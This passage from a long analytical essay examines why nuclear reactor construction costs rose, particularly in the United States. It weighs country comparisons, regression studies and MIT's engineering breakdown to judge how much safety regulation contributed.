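The paper concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend". Nordhaus made the point more strongly in *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear research group where he and Lovering worked. He wrote that costs depend mainly on policies and institutions, and that with the right ones a country can build reactors "quickly, safely, and cheaply".

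In this study, the median overnight cost of American plants still under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident was 2.8 times that of plants finished before it. Their median lead time was 2.2 times as long. Pielke attributes the cost gap to rework and redesign that regulators demanded during construction, since overnight cost excludes interest.

Comparing reactors finished before and after the Three Mile Island accident overstates the accident's effect on costs. Costs had already nearly tripled among reactors finished before it. Sorting reactors by completion date also exaggerates the contrast. If two utilities started identical plants in 1972, and one took six years while the other took nine, the first would be counted as before the accident and the second as after, even if the accident affected neither. Delay from any cause also raises overnight cost, because engineers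 and supervisors stay on the payroll longer.

Some utilities built reactors fairly cheaply during this period. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, an online summary of the study, mentions St. Lucie 2 in Florida, which took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. New safety rules probably account for a good part of the 2.8 figure, but it also reflects everything else that went wrong for the plants it covers.

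### The critics and the reply

Two groups of critics replied in the same journal. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, advised serious students to look elsewhere. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in a critique led from the University of Sussex (*Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*), found the data useful but the conclusions overstated.

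Both groups objected to the use of overnight cost, arguing that a study that leaves out interest cannot show what reactors really cost. By the paper's own account, interest makes up 46 percent of the upfront cost of an American reactor on average, and anywhere from 12 to 54 percent under reasonable assumptions. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that financing differs so much between countries and decades that including it would hide any trend in construction costs. Lovering added in the interview that American overnight costs rose even after correcting for longer construction times.

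Investors need the total cost, including interest, but overnight cost is more useful for finding out whether plants came to need more labour and materials. Estimating the cost of regulation requires both, because licensing delays raise costs largely through interest. Including interest would make the American increase steeper, since lead times more than doubled. It would probably not reverse the fall in South Korea, where the cheaper plants took around 50 to 58 months to build. At 8 percent, interest over that time adds about a fifth to the overnight cost, far too little to cancel a fall of half.

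Gilbert and colleagues also complained that the paper left out cost overruns. In their set of 180 reactors, more than 97 percent went over budget. The average overrun was 117 percent, compared with 71 percent for hydroelectric dams and 1 percent for solar plants. Lovering and colleagues replied that their critics were confusing the trend in actual costs with the gap between estimates and final costs. If a utility budgets $4 billion for each of ten reactors and every one costs $6 billion, all ten overrun by 50 percent, yet the tenth costs no more than the first. Overruns make reactors a risky investment, but they don't show that costs must keep rising. The critics' data included no South Korean reactors, so they could not test the case that mattered most to the paper's conclusion.

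The objection to the French data is partly right. The auditors' total of €73 billion, which Lovering and colleagues used, left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and pre-operating costs, as well as interest, which EDF put at €23 billion. Koomey and colleagues therefore give the full cost as €106 billion. The omissions make French reactors look too cheap. They may also hide a steeper rise, depending on which reactors the missing money paid for. If EDF spent the €10 billion evenly across the fleet, the trend hardly changes. The rise would match Grubler's figure of 3.5 times only if EDF had spent nearly all of it on the last four reactors.

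Koomey and colleagues had a stronger argument about the earliest American reactors. The demonstration plants had capacities of a couple of hundred megawatts at most, and the turnkey plants 600 to 800, so their falling costs are weak evidence about the 1,000-megawatt reactors that came next. Without these early plants, the American record has no early decline in costs, and the argument against inevitable escalation depends on later reactors in other countries.

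Among those countries, Koomey and colleagues accepted only South Korea as a case of falling costs, and they did not trust its figures, which came from the national nuclear utility and had not been independently audited. Gilbert and colleagues noticed that the paper gave the number of Korean reactors as 24, 25, 26 and 28 in different places. The country had only 24 in 2014, so some of the costs were probably estimates for unfinished plants. The Breakthrough Institute now offers the data for download, so other researchers can check the calculations, but they still have to rely on the utility's cost figures.

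Still, the fall in Korean costs is hard to dismiss altogether. If the utility had always understated its costs by the same proportion, the trend would be right anyway. The understatement would have to grow over time to produce a false decline. Estimates for unfinished plants would affect only the newest reactors, where costs had already stopped falling, so the true rebound may be larger than recorded. Gilbert and colleagues also wanted the data adjusted for wages and materials. Korean wages rose quickly over these decades, so adjusting for them would probably make the fall look bigger.

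The critics also thought the paper misrepresented Hultman and Koomey's earlier work on Three Mile Island. Hultman and Koomey had argued that the industry was already in trouble, and pointed out that 40 percent of American cancellations came before the accident. They had never denied that the accident raised costs.

Koomey and colleagues also objected to charts that pooled all the countries, because reactors have no single learning rate. Lovering and colleagues had said much the same in their conclusions, and they accused the critics of confusing learning curves with experience curves. A learning curve usually describes what a firm gains by repeating a job, while an experience curve plots cost against everything an industry has built. An experience curve can therefore rise even while every builder is improving, so Grubler's "negative learning" may involve no loss of skill.

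If the Korean figures are even roughly right, so is the paper's narrow conclusion that nothing in the technology forces each new reactor to cost more than the last. The study does not measure safety, so it cannot support Nordhaus's bolder claim that cheap reactors were built safely.

### Japan, South Korea and China

Japan's first reactors were small, imported and very expensive. Pielke gives about $12,400 per kilowatt, in 2010 dollars, for a 10-megawatt demonstration plant begun in 1960. As utilities moved to larger and increasingly Japanese designs, costs fell to between $1,300 and $2,400 for reactors started through the late 1970s. Projects begun from the 1980s until the last one in 2004 cost about $2,200 to $5,700. Japanese costs therefore rose to a higher level and varied widely around it, but they did not keep climbing as American costs did. Construction took only about 48 months on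 average. Lovering and colleagues credit Japan and South Korea with gradually improving stable designs instead of starting again with each generation.

South Korea began with large foreign reactors. Construction of the first, Kori 1, began in 1972 and cost about $3,500 per kilowatt. By 1997 the country was starting reactors that cost about half as much, $1,690. It had adopted a standard design in 1984 and built it repeatedly, and a single utility designs, builds and runs its plants. The latest reactors in the data, larger ones started between 2008 and 2013, cost between $1,762 and $2,061, so Pielke puts the overall fall at about 40 percent. They took 72 to 79 months to build, partly because of a 2012 scandal over the certification of parts. The scandal raises the possibility that lax checking helped keep some Korean plants cheap.

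Korea's costs fell by half, but from a high starting point. Gilbert and colleagues observed that Korea's recent cost of around $2,000 was at the high end of costs for reactors started worldwide in the 1970s. The reduction is a real achievement, but a more modest one than the halving suggests, because it brought Korea's costs down to a level that other countries had already reached.

China has the largest recent programme. In *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) collected construction costs from public sources for the Chinese fleet, which had reached 58 operating reactors by 2024. They found that overnight cost had halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly level. They also found that costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s and at least doubled in France. Pielke uses the same data but reports a much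 steeper fall in China, from about $5,180 per kilowatt at Daya Bay, begun in 1987 with French technology, to about $1,300 for the newest units. Because Pielke compares one early plant with the latest ones, the halving is the safer description of the trend.

Liu and colleagues think the main cause was the replacement of imports with Chinese components. In the 1990s, Chinese firms did the civil engineering and made the simpler conventional parts. Between 2005 and 2010 they moved on to safety-critical parts, such as reactor cores, while China built about 30 reactors to two domestic designs. Some Chinese-made tubes, cranes and pumps cost half as much as imported ones. Plants with a larger share of domestic content also tended to be cheaper per kilowatt.

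That last correlation is weaker evidence than the component prices. The domestic share grew over the same years in which Chinese builders gained experience and built larger plants, so a line fitted to the plants' costs cannot isolate its effect. Liu and colleagues also credit stable regulation, cheap loans to state-owned companies, reliable demand and good project management. France also replaced American parts with its own, but its costs rose. Liu and colleagues attribute this to France abandoning a proven design in the process, and say that South Korea succeeded with an approach much like China's.

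China's experience after the 2011 Fukushima accident is more directly relevant to regulation. China adopted advanced safety features more quickly, yet its costs stayed largely stable. The features may have been cheap, or savings elsewhere may have offset their cost. Either way, a country can add safety equipment to its reactors without cost increases like those in the United States.

### What so few countries can show

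South Korea and China are counterexamples to the claim that reactors always get more expensive, if their figures are sound. Independently audited costs are largely missing for all of East Asia. France probably has the best-audited record outside the United States, but even there economists disagree about whether costs rose by half or more than tripled.

The comparison is much less useful for finding the cause of the cost increases. It covers eight countries, counting China, and their regulation, state ownership, wages, standardization and industrial policy tend to vary together, which makes the effects hard to separate. France, South Korea and China all had powerful state-owned builders, repeated designs, fairly stable rules and a government committed to nuclear power. The United States had many private utilities, dozens of designs and changing rules. Any of these differences, or several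 together, could explain why US costs rose so much more.

Japan and France narrow the possible explanations for these cost differences a little. Japan avoided the worst of the American cost increase even though private utilities ordered most of its reactors, so state ownership cannot be essential for limiting costs. French costs rose by at least half under a single state utility and a compliant regulator, so those conditions were not enough to keep costs level.

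The causes may also have made each other worse. Lovering told Reimers that after Three Mile Island, American engineers had to improvise different safety fixes because every plant was different. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, France could apply a smaller set of fixes to all the plants it was building. If so, the same safety requirement costs more in a country with many designs, and the extra cost can't be clearly divided between the rule and the lack of standardization. Standardization also has a risk, since Grubler notes that when EDF found a flaw in a standard part, such as the reactor lids, it had to fix every reactor in the series.

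National averages cannot show how much regulation affected nuclear costs. Researchers can learn more by comparing plants within one country, where wages and institutions differ less and the dates of rule changes are known.

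## Statistical studies of individual plants

Among American reactors completed in 1986, overnight cost varied more than threefold, from about €2,000 per kilowatt at Catawba 2 to €6,250 at Hope Creek in 2010 euros, according to *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013). The NRC regulated both plants, so the text of the federal rules can't explain the gap by itself. Economists have used regressions to look for the causes of such differences.

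### What a regression can separate

A regression estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. In most nuclear studies the outcome is a plant's overnight cost per kilowatt after inflation, and a simple version looks like this:

log(cost) = a + b × log(size) + c × log(lead time) + d × log(builder's experience) + e × (start year) + error

If *b* is −0.5, a reactor 10 percent larger than another costs about 5 percent less per kilowatt when all other variables in the equation are the same.

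Regulation is hard to include in these studies. Researchers usually don't know how many backfits each plant had to make or what each one cost, so they use the year construction started as a proxy for the rules. But the start year also reflects everything else that changed, such as the ambitions of reactor designers and the skill of the available crews. Costs were already climbing before most of the rules existed. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* quotes an AEC report of March 1968 that put the increase over the previous year at 15 to 20 percent. About 6 percent came from labour and materials, and the AEC also listed more expensive borrowing and longer schedules. Correcting for inflation and leaving out interest removes some of this increase, but not all.

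### Komanoff and the count of rules

Charles Komanoff's *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) was the most influential of the early studies. It used one regression for 46 nuclear units completed between 1971 and 1978 and another for 116 coal units, according to Phung's *Theory and Evidence for Using the Economy-of-Scale Law in Power Plant Economics* (1987). The coal plants are a useful comparison because their builders paid the same wages and bought much the same steel and concrete, so general construction inflation would not explain any faster rise in nuclear costs.

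Nuclear construction costs rose faster than coal's in the 1970s. The Multinational Monitor (1986) describes a study from 1979 to 1981, apparently Komanoff's, in which a nuclear plant cost barely more to build than a coal plant at the start of the decade and over 1.5 times as much at the end. The coal costs included the scrubbers that new pollution rules had added. Since nuclear fuel is cheap, a reactor could cost perhaps 20 to 40 percent more to build than a coal plant and still compete. The study predicted that the ratio would keep rising, to between 1.75 and 2.65.

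Industry representatives were sceptical. In The Christian Science Monitor's *King Coal*, a spokesman for the Atomic Industrial Forum expected nuclear construction costs to level off, and another industry representative argued that the 1970s had been an exceptional decade for regulatory change. Costs didn't level off in time for the plants then under construction. Komanoff was right to forecast trouble, but that doesn't show he had identified the right cause.

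Komanoff measured regulation by the total capacity of the nuclear sector, in line with his argument that regulators tighten the rules as the fleet grows. He also counted the regulatory guides, in which the AEC and later the NRC described acceptable ways to design and build a plant. According to Pielke, Komanoff counted 21 guides in 1971 and 143 in 1978. All of this growth came before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, although Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel cite a similar count as evidence of what happened after it.

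The count is a crude measure. The series was new in 1971, so some of the growth may come from the regulator writing down requirements it had previously made case by case. The guides also vary widely in scope. The NRC's list, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, includes one on splices in reinforcing bars, revised in 1973 and withdrawn in 1981, and another on earthquake instruments, revised in 1974. A revision might cost a builder more than a new guide, but it doesn't change the count.

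### Rules, delay and management

Five years after Komanoff's book, the government economists James Hewlett, Robin Cantor and Colleen Rizy applied his method to better data in the Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*. They examined reactors begun between 1966 and 1977, testing both a weighted count of regulations and the size of the nuclear sector as predictors of cost. Neither predicted costs better than calendar time did, because all three rose together. The same problem weakens the support that Komanoff's data give his theory of fleet growth, since anything that increased steadily through the 1970s would have fitted the data about as well.

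So they used the start date instead, and found that overnight cost rose about 9 percent a year with other factors held constant. They attributed this to the combined effect of industry learning and the rules in force at the start. If learning lowered costs, the rules must have added more than 9 percent a year.

Construction time mattered nearly as much. A plant that took 1 percent longer to build cost about 1.2 percent more, even though overnight cost excludes interest. Reactors begun in 1974–75 cost 3.8 times as much as those begun in 1966–67. An increase of 9 percent a year doubles the cost over eight years, and the growth in average lead time from 91 months to 132 would add another 56 percent. By rough arithmetic, the two effects together would multiply the cost by about 3.1.

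The utilities' own forecasts divide the increase in a similar way. Their estimates at the start of construction doubled over those eight years, from $298 to $615 per kilowatt in 1982 dollars, presumably in part because utilities were designing to stricter rules. But the first group of plants cost about twice the original estimate, and the later group nearly four times. The estimates did not account for whatever caused that gap to widen.

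Changing rules may be one reason slow projects cost more, since a slow project is exposed to more of them. Hewlett and colleagues listed other possible reasons: idle crews kept on the payroll, the cost of laying off and rehiring workers, and falling morale. They could not separate regulatory causes from managerial ones, and said that doing so would take detailed histories of each plant.

They did find that management made a large difference. Utilities that managed their own construction built reactors for about 35 percent less than those that hired an outside manager, and only the self-managing utilities' costs fell with experience. The 35 percent gap probably overstates what a utility could have saved by managing its own construction, because the utilities that did so may already have been the most capable. In *Nuclear Power*, Komanoff (2026) blames the cost of both pairs of Vogtle reactors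 on mismanagement by Georgia Power, their lead owner and builder. Komanoff, once a prominent opponent of nuclear power, now supports it and expects new American reactors to average $8,200 per kilowatt or less.

### Estimating cost and construction time together

Delays raise a plant's cost, but cost also affects how long construction takes. A utility can pay for overtime to finish sooner, or slow down a project it can't afford. An ordinary regression doesn't separate these effects, so Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015), in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, estimated one equation for cost and another for lead time. The figures below come from their 2013 working paper, which had 128 observations from the United States and France, with each pair of French reactors counted once.

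To isolate the effect of lead time, the study used expected growth in electricity demand. Utilities want plants sooner when demand is growing quickly, but demand growth should not directly affect construction costs. However, American demand growth slowed in the same years that safety rules multiplied, so the estimated effect of lead time may partly reflect stricter rules. The study included a time trend to guard against this, but a smooth trend can't capture every change in regulation.

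| Factor | Coefficient for cost | Coefficient for lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 1.933 | – |
| Reactor size | −0.769 | 0.125 |
| Firm's experience with the same model | −0.142 | 0.009* |
| Firm's experience with other models | 0.025* | 0.026 |
| Other firms' experience with other models | −0.068* | 0.141 |
| Similarity of reactors under construction | 0.454* | −0.566 |
| Utility as its own architect-engineer | −0.256 | 0.009* |
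| Three Mile Island, US reactors | −0.058* | 0.272 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The "firm" in the table is the architect-engineer, which supervises construction and coordinates the contractors. Experience lowered cost only when the same firm built the same model again. The coefficient for this experience is −0.124, allowing for its tiny effect on lead time. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel interpret this as a saving of 12.4 percent on the second unit, but the learning-rate formula gives 1 − 2^(−0.124), or about 8 percent for each doubling of experience. Experience with different models did not lower cost and was associated with longer construction.

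The similarity measure adds up the squared market shares of the reactor models under construction in a country. Ten identical reactors score 1, and ten different ones score 0.1. Moving from the average American score of 0.15 to the French 0.47 would shorten construction by about 17 percent. The shorter construction time alone would cut cost by about 30 percent. Utilities also did better when they ran their own projects, as the American economists had found, and in this study the difference was about 23 percent.

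In another version of the model, they added each country's stock of nuclear patents, giving older patents less weight. A 10 percent larger stock was associated with about 14 percent higher costs. They attribute this to nuclear innovation having mostly served safety, which made reactors safer but more expensive. That is plausible, but the patent figure is a national total, the same for every reactor started in a country in a given year. Tighter rules could have raised both patents and costs, in which case the patent coefficient partly reflects regulation.

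Adding patents also cut the coefficient on lead time from 1.933 to 1.064, and the lower estimate was only marginally significant. It implies that a 10 percent delay would raise cost by about 11 percent instead of 20. Because the estimate changes so much when one variable is added, the results support the claim that delay is expensive but not any particular figure for the added cost.

### America without Three Mile Island

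Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, estimated how many reactors the United States would have had without the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, rather than explaining costs. They used a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries chosen to resemble the United States before the accident. The estimated effect is the difference between the two after the accident. By 2020 the synthetic United States had 284 reactors, while the real one had 96.

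The synthetic United States matched the real one poorly for much of the period before the accident. In 1970 the real country had 78 reactors and the synthetic one had 49. A larger problem is the choice of comparison countries. Poberejsky and Gex considered Belgium, Spain and Sweden unsuitable because they too had cut back construction, and preferred countries that kept building, such as France, Japan and the Soviet Union. Excluding countries because they cut back makes it almost certain that the comparison group will keep building. France and Japan also lacked America's cheap coal and gas.

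The study then assumed that the accident had held back reactor technology. Patents for obtaining energy from radioactive sources collapsed after 1979, and in 65 years of data, each additional patent in that class was associated with nearly 7 more megawatts of capacity in the average new reactor. The study estimated that without the collapse, new reactors would have reached about 4,000 megawatts by 2020, three times the size of those being built. Yet patents on nuclear reactors themselves, a separate class, showed no relationship with reactor size. This suggests that the first class of patents and reactor size rose and stalled together without one causing the other.

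The headline result, 450 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity and some 2.3 million premature deaths avoided, depends heavily on these giant reactors. Without them, the same method gives about 200 gigawatts, roughly double the actual fleet. Poberejsky and Gex did not model construction cost, so even for the lower figure they assume that utilities would have kept buying reactors whose cost had nearly tripled before the accident.

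There is better evidence that the Three Mile Island accident hastened the industry's decline. Utilities abandoned three reactors in mid-construction before 1979 and 32 between 1980 and 1984. High real interest rates after 1981 may have contributed, but the change was abrupt.

### Missing rules and missing plants

A few researchers have measured part of the regulatory process directly. Linda Cohen (1979), in *Essays on the Economics of Licensing Nuclear Power Plants*, studied plants licensed between 1967 and 1978 and concluded that public participation in licensing had a major effect on their cost. She traced this to the regulators' inability to settle certain issues permanently. Unlike measures based on dates, her measure can differ between plants of the same age. However, opponents may have chosen to fight plants that already had problems.

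Cancelled plants are a harder problem because they have no final cost. Utilities cancelled 42 of the 94 American reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Suppose three reactors are on course to cost $2,000, $3,000 and $5,000 per kilowatt, and the owner of the most expensive one cancels it. The recorded average will be $2,500 instead of $3,333. If new rules had raised that reactor's cost the most, a regression on the completed reactors will understate the cost of the rules.

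The choice of plants can also distort estimates of lead times. Hewlett and colleagues found that among reactors begun after 1972, later ones were built faster, and suggested that learning might be the reason. But they included only reactors due to open by the end of 1986. A reactor begun in December 1977 was therefore included only if it took nine years or less, so the slower projects among the later starts were missing.

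### How the regressions compare with the country histories

The regressions support the view that repeating a reactor design saves money. In a 2010 study of French reactors, Komanoff found that real costs rose 3 to 4 percent a year, but that building many identical reactors at once lowered costs substantially.

The regressions suggest that Three Mile Island had a much smaller effect than the 2.8-fold gap that Lovering and colleagues found. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, whose equations control for the existing trend, estimate that the accident lengthened American construction by about 31 percent. That implies that costs rose by about 70 percent, or by about a third when the equations also include patents.

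The studies also differ on the effect of reactor size. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's estimates imply that a reactor 25 percent larger costs about 11 percent less per kilowatt, even after allowing for slower construction. Hewlett and colleagues thought the delay outweighed the saving, making the larger reactor about 7 percent more expensive.

Standardization does not explain every difference between countries. When Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel extended their analysis of lead times to six countries, greater similarity was again associated with faster construction. Yet Britain, which had the highest average similarity score of the six (0.86), took 8.6 years to build a reactor, while Japan, which scored 0.34, took 4.1 years.

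## Engineering breakdowns of where the money went

Engineers can break a plant's budget into items and see which ones grew, whereas a regression starts from each plant's total cost. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020), by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the most detailed attempt at this. It covers the whole American fleet, then the accounts of one typical plant, and finally a single building. Two of its figures, 72% and 30%, are easy to mistake for regulation's share of the cost increase.

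### A learning rate of minus 115 percent

Using the overnight costs of 107 American plants, the team estimated a learning rate of −115 percent, meaning that the cost of a new plant rose by about 115 percent each time the country's nuclear capacity doubled. Guidelines for estimating the cost of future reactors commonly assume that it will fall by about 6 percent per doubling.

An average across many designs could hide savings within each one, so the team drew separate cost curves for the four standard designs with more than 8 gigawatts of American capacity, the point after which savings should appear according to one set of guidelines. Costs rose in all four. The rates below come from an earlier version of the work, Eash-Gates's 2019 master's thesis, *Modeling barriers to cost change in solar and nuclear energy technologies*. A "loop" is a circuit of pipes that carries heat away from the reactor.

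| Plants | Learning rate | Cost after two doublings (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All 107 | −115% | 4.6 |
| Westinghouse three-loop | −94% | 3.8 |
| General Electric BWR-4 | −50% | 2.3 |
| Combustion Engineering two-loop | −49% | 2.2 |
| Westinghouse four-loop | −31% | 1.7 |

For three of the four designs, the first plant was the cheapest. MIT News' *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S* summarized this as a finding that reusing a design costs more than building it the first time. This is a poor argument against standardization, because the later plants of each design were built under stricter rules and the curves don't correct for the date. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, who allowed for a time trend, found that a firm saved money by repeating a model. Other cost increases could easily hide a saving of 8 percent per doubling. The MIT team also acknowledged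 that plants with the same reactor differed in other ways.

Eash-Gates suggested in the thesis that standardization had at least slowed the increase, since costs rose less per doubling of capacity for all four designs than for the industry. This doesn't follow, because a single design doubles its capacity more often than the industry does. Suppose one design grows from 1 gigawatt to 16, which is four doublings, while the whole industry grows from 25 to 100, which is two. The design's cost rises fivefold at a rate of −50 percent, slightly more than the industry's 4.6-fold rise at −115 percent.

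### Which items grew between 1976 and 1987

To find out which costs had risen, the MIT team compared 61 cost accounts in 1976 and 1987 for a plant with a Westinghouse four-loop reactor. The accounts came from a database that the engineering company United Engineers and Constructors kept for the US Department of Energy. According to the company's *Phase 9 update (1987) report for the Energy Economic Data Base Program*, the estimates represent American construction experience at the time. They describe a reference plant rather than the actual costs of a real project.

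The plant's cost per watt is the sum of the 61 accounts divided by its electrical output. An account's share of the increase is the amount it grew divided by the amount the total grew, so an account that shrank has a negative share. If engineering went from $100 to $300 per kilowatt while the whole plant went from $1,000 to $2,000, engineering's share of the increase would be 20 percent.

Indirect costs made up 72 percent of the increase. These are the costs of activities that support construction, while direct costs are for the materials, equipment and labour that go into a physical part of the plant, such as a wall or a turbine. The four cost categories that contributed most were all indirect: head-office engineering, on-site supervision, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes.

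Indirect costs were a much smaller share of a plant's total cost than of the increase in cost. *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), an analysis from the think tank Institute for Progress, reproduces a 1980 government breakdown in which they made up roughly a third of the total. It also cites an estimate that labour spending rose 18.7 percent a year between 1976 and 1988, while materials spending rose 7.7 percent and general inflation was 5.5 percent. More than half of the labour spending went to engineers, supervisors, inspectors and other professionals.

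The reactor itself had not changed, so something else must have created all this office work. In 1988 the compilers of the database blamed the spread of safety rules and codes, and the way utilities and designers reacted to them. They also listed rework, inflexible quality requirements, managers preoccupied with inspections, and the low morale that resulted. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) quotes the same database as attributing most of the increase to "accountability type requirements". These included regulatory reviews, but also project control, design review and testing, some of which any careful builder would do. The compilers, an engineering company, knew the industry well but were not neutral judges of how much was the regulator's fault. They also didn't estimate how much each cause contributed, so we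 can't work out from their list what fraction of the 72 percent regulation caused.

### One building from 1976 to 2017

For causes, the team turned to the containment building, the airtight shell of steel and concrete around the reactor. It holds in radioactive material during an accident and shields the reactor from outside impacts. It is the plant's largest safety structure, and its simple shape allowed the team to work out quantities from public drawings. For each part of the building they used, in simplified form:

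direct cost = volume × (price of materials + hourly wage ÷ volume installed per worker-hour)

Suppose concrete costs $100 per cubic metre, and a worker paid $40 an hour installs a fifth of a cubic metre per hour. Labour then costs $200 per cubic metre, and the total is $300. If the worker's output halves, labour costs $400 and the total rises to $500, even though the wage and the price of concrete have not changed.

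Several of these quantities changed at once, so the team used logarithms to divide the cost increase among them. For example, if a wall becomes three times as thick while its material doubles in price, its cost rises sixfold, say from $100 to $600. The method divides the extra $500 in the ratio of log 3 to log 2, attributing about $307 to thickness and $193 to price.

According to the thesis, the building's direct cost rose 25 percent between 1976 and 1987 and another 61 percent by 2017, doubling overall. In the first period, the building's dimensions stayed the same, and the cost rose mainly because productivity fell. Workers installed 40 percent less steel and 50 percent less concrete per hour. The drop for steel added more to the cost because steelworkers earned more.

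After 1987 the main cause was a new design, Westinghouse's AP1000, which the builders of Vogtle 3 and 4 used. It has passive cooling, so in an emergency natural forces such as rising warm air carry heat away with less need for operators to act. Westinghouse had to separate the steel shell from the concrete around it to let air flow between them. Each layer then had to stand up by itself, and the steel became five times as thick. The thicker steel accounted for 70 percent of the cost increase in this period. The new shell also used cheaper steel that crews could install faster, but the savings did not offset the cost of the extra material.

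This means that the containment building's costs after 1987 may not represent costs in the rest of the plant. Westinghouse's passive cooling design used more steel in the building, partly so that the company could remove equipment elsewhere. According to IFP, the design was intended to use 35 percent fewer pumps, 60 percent fewer valves and 75 percent less piping. A study of the piping alone might have found that the new design cut costs.

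### How slowly crews worked

American builders as a whole installed about 14 percent less material per hour at the end of the period than at the start. Productivity in nuclear construction fell five to six times as fast, so industry-wide problems can explain only a small part of the nuclear decline.

The sharpest drop came between 1979 and 1980, just after the accident at Three Mile Island. Management and training seldom get that much worse across an industry in one year, so the timing suggests that the response to the accident caused the drop.

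In the years after the accident, crews took two to three times as long to install steel and concrete as the industry's later cost guidelines assumed. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that at Vogtle and at V.C. Summer, an abandoned project in South Carolina, steel took three to four times as long as the guidelines allowed and concrete took eight to thirteen times as long. These delays help explain why the two projects went so far over budget. They don't measure how much productivity had fallen since the 1970s, because the guidelines reflect an estimator's assumptions rather than what American crews had once achieved.

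Both projects used large prefabricated steel modules meant to save labour on site. Workers still had to weld the modules together and run pipes and cables through them. The MIT team thought that extra quality checks on the modules and gaps in training may have cancelled the savings.

According to IFP, a 1980 survey of nuclear construction workers found that they lost 11 hours a week to waiting for materials and tools, 8 to overcrowding and coordinating with other crews, and almost 6 to redoing work. Altogether, about three quarters of their working time was unproductive.

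### How the team assigned causes

Knowing that productivity fell or that steel got thicker does not tell us why. The team therefore sorted each change under one or more broader causes:

- *Research and development* covers changes that needed long work away from the site, such as a new containment design.
- *Process interference, safety* covers inspectors and other safety staff slowing the work on the site.
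- *Worsening despite doing* covers crews getting slower with practice for other reasons, such as missing tools or low morale.
- *Other* covers changes from outside the industry, such as wages and the price of concrete.

They made these assignments from their knowledge of engineering and construction, then checked them against patents and journal papers. They assigned the fall in productivity from 1976 to 1987 to three categories. They counted changes in building procedures under new quality-assurance rules as research and development, the NRC's new practice of stationing inspectors at construction sites as interference, and shortages of tools and materials as "worsening despite doing". The data show only how much steel or concrete a crew installed per hour, so dividing the slowdown among these causes is largely a matter of judgement.

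In the accepted manuscript, research and development accounts for roughly 30 percent of the increase in the building's direct cost from 1976 to 2017, and changes on the site account for roughly 70 percent. Of those 70 percentage points, interference for safety makes up about 30 and worsening despite doing about 40. The research and development share is probably only 30 percent, even though thicker steel was so expensive, because the team also counted under this heading the savings from the new design, whose steel was cheaper and faster to install.

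In the abstract of the published article, Eash-Gates and colleagues gave no percentage for safety but wrote that containment costs had more than doubled "due only in part to safety regulations". The accompanying summary gives falling on-site productivity as the primary cause, which agrees with the manuscript's 70 percent. In a later conference abstract, Eash-Gates and colleagues again described direct interference for safety as a significant cause but not the only one.

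In the thesis, Eash-Gates had sorted the causes differently, dividing research and development into work to improve the plant's performance, work to meet a safety target by any suitable means, and work to meet a specific safety demand. Eash-Gates counted some of the design changes as safety measures and concluded that safety and non-safety factors had been "comparably influential". Both versions analyzed the same building, so the share attributed to safety depends heavily on how the causes are categorized.

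### What 72 and 30 percent do not mean

The 72 percent is the share of the cost increase that came from engineering, supervision and support, not the share caused by regulation. Some of that spending went on satisfying the NRC, but some went on managing projects that were late for other reasons, and some on payroll taxes, which rise with any increase in staff.

The 30 percent estimate of regulation's effect covers only the direct cost of one structure, over about four decades. That structure made up 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987. IFP applies the figure to the whole plant and to about one decade, writing that the MIT study traced at least 30 percent of the increase in plant costs between 1976 and 1988 to regulation.

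If the containment made up 3.5 percent of a plant's cost and then doubled in price, it added 3.5 percent to the plant's original cost. The interference that the team estimated was 30 percent of that increase, or about 1 percent of the plant's original cost. Regulation surely added much more to the cost of the whole plant, but this study did not estimate how much. The team did argue that their findings about materials and labour should carry over to other structures that crews build on site, since civil works make up 30 to 50 percent of a plant's cost. That is reasonable for the slow pouring of concrete, but less convincing for the exact share due to inspectors.

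### Why 30 percent may be too low

Rules add costs most visibly when an inspector stops a concrete pour, but they also lead to redesign, rework and paperwork. The MIT team placed much of that under other headings, and said that "worsening despite doing" may be linked indirectly to safety rules.

IFP quotes an account from the Diablo Canyon plant in California of what happened when two components interfered with each other. The crew had to document the conflict, refer it to an engineer, and wait days or weeks for an approved drawing, whereas a crew at an ordinary plant would have moved one of the components. The Diablo Canyon crew worked on another job while they waited, then came back. This happened thousands of times. A survey might record the lost hours as poor coordination, although a quality-assurance rule had caused the wait.

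The same difficulty affects missing materials, which the MIT team considered largely independent of safety requirements. Suppliers of nuclear-grade parts must document every step of manufacture, so many companies stay out of the market, which makes parts expensive and hard to get. IFP cites an estimate that quality-control requirements account for 23 percent of the cost of concrete in a nuclear plant and 41 percent of the cost of structural steel. The reinforcing steel can be the same material that builders use elsewhere, with more testing and paperwork.

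In *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, Nordhaus and his colleagues at the Breakthrough Institute argue that the real cost of regulation lies in the reactor's hardware. Their example is the EPR, the latest French design, which has two containment systems and four independent backup cooling systems, and needs about twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as any earlier commercial reactor. On this view, much of what the MIT team called research and development was a response to regulators.

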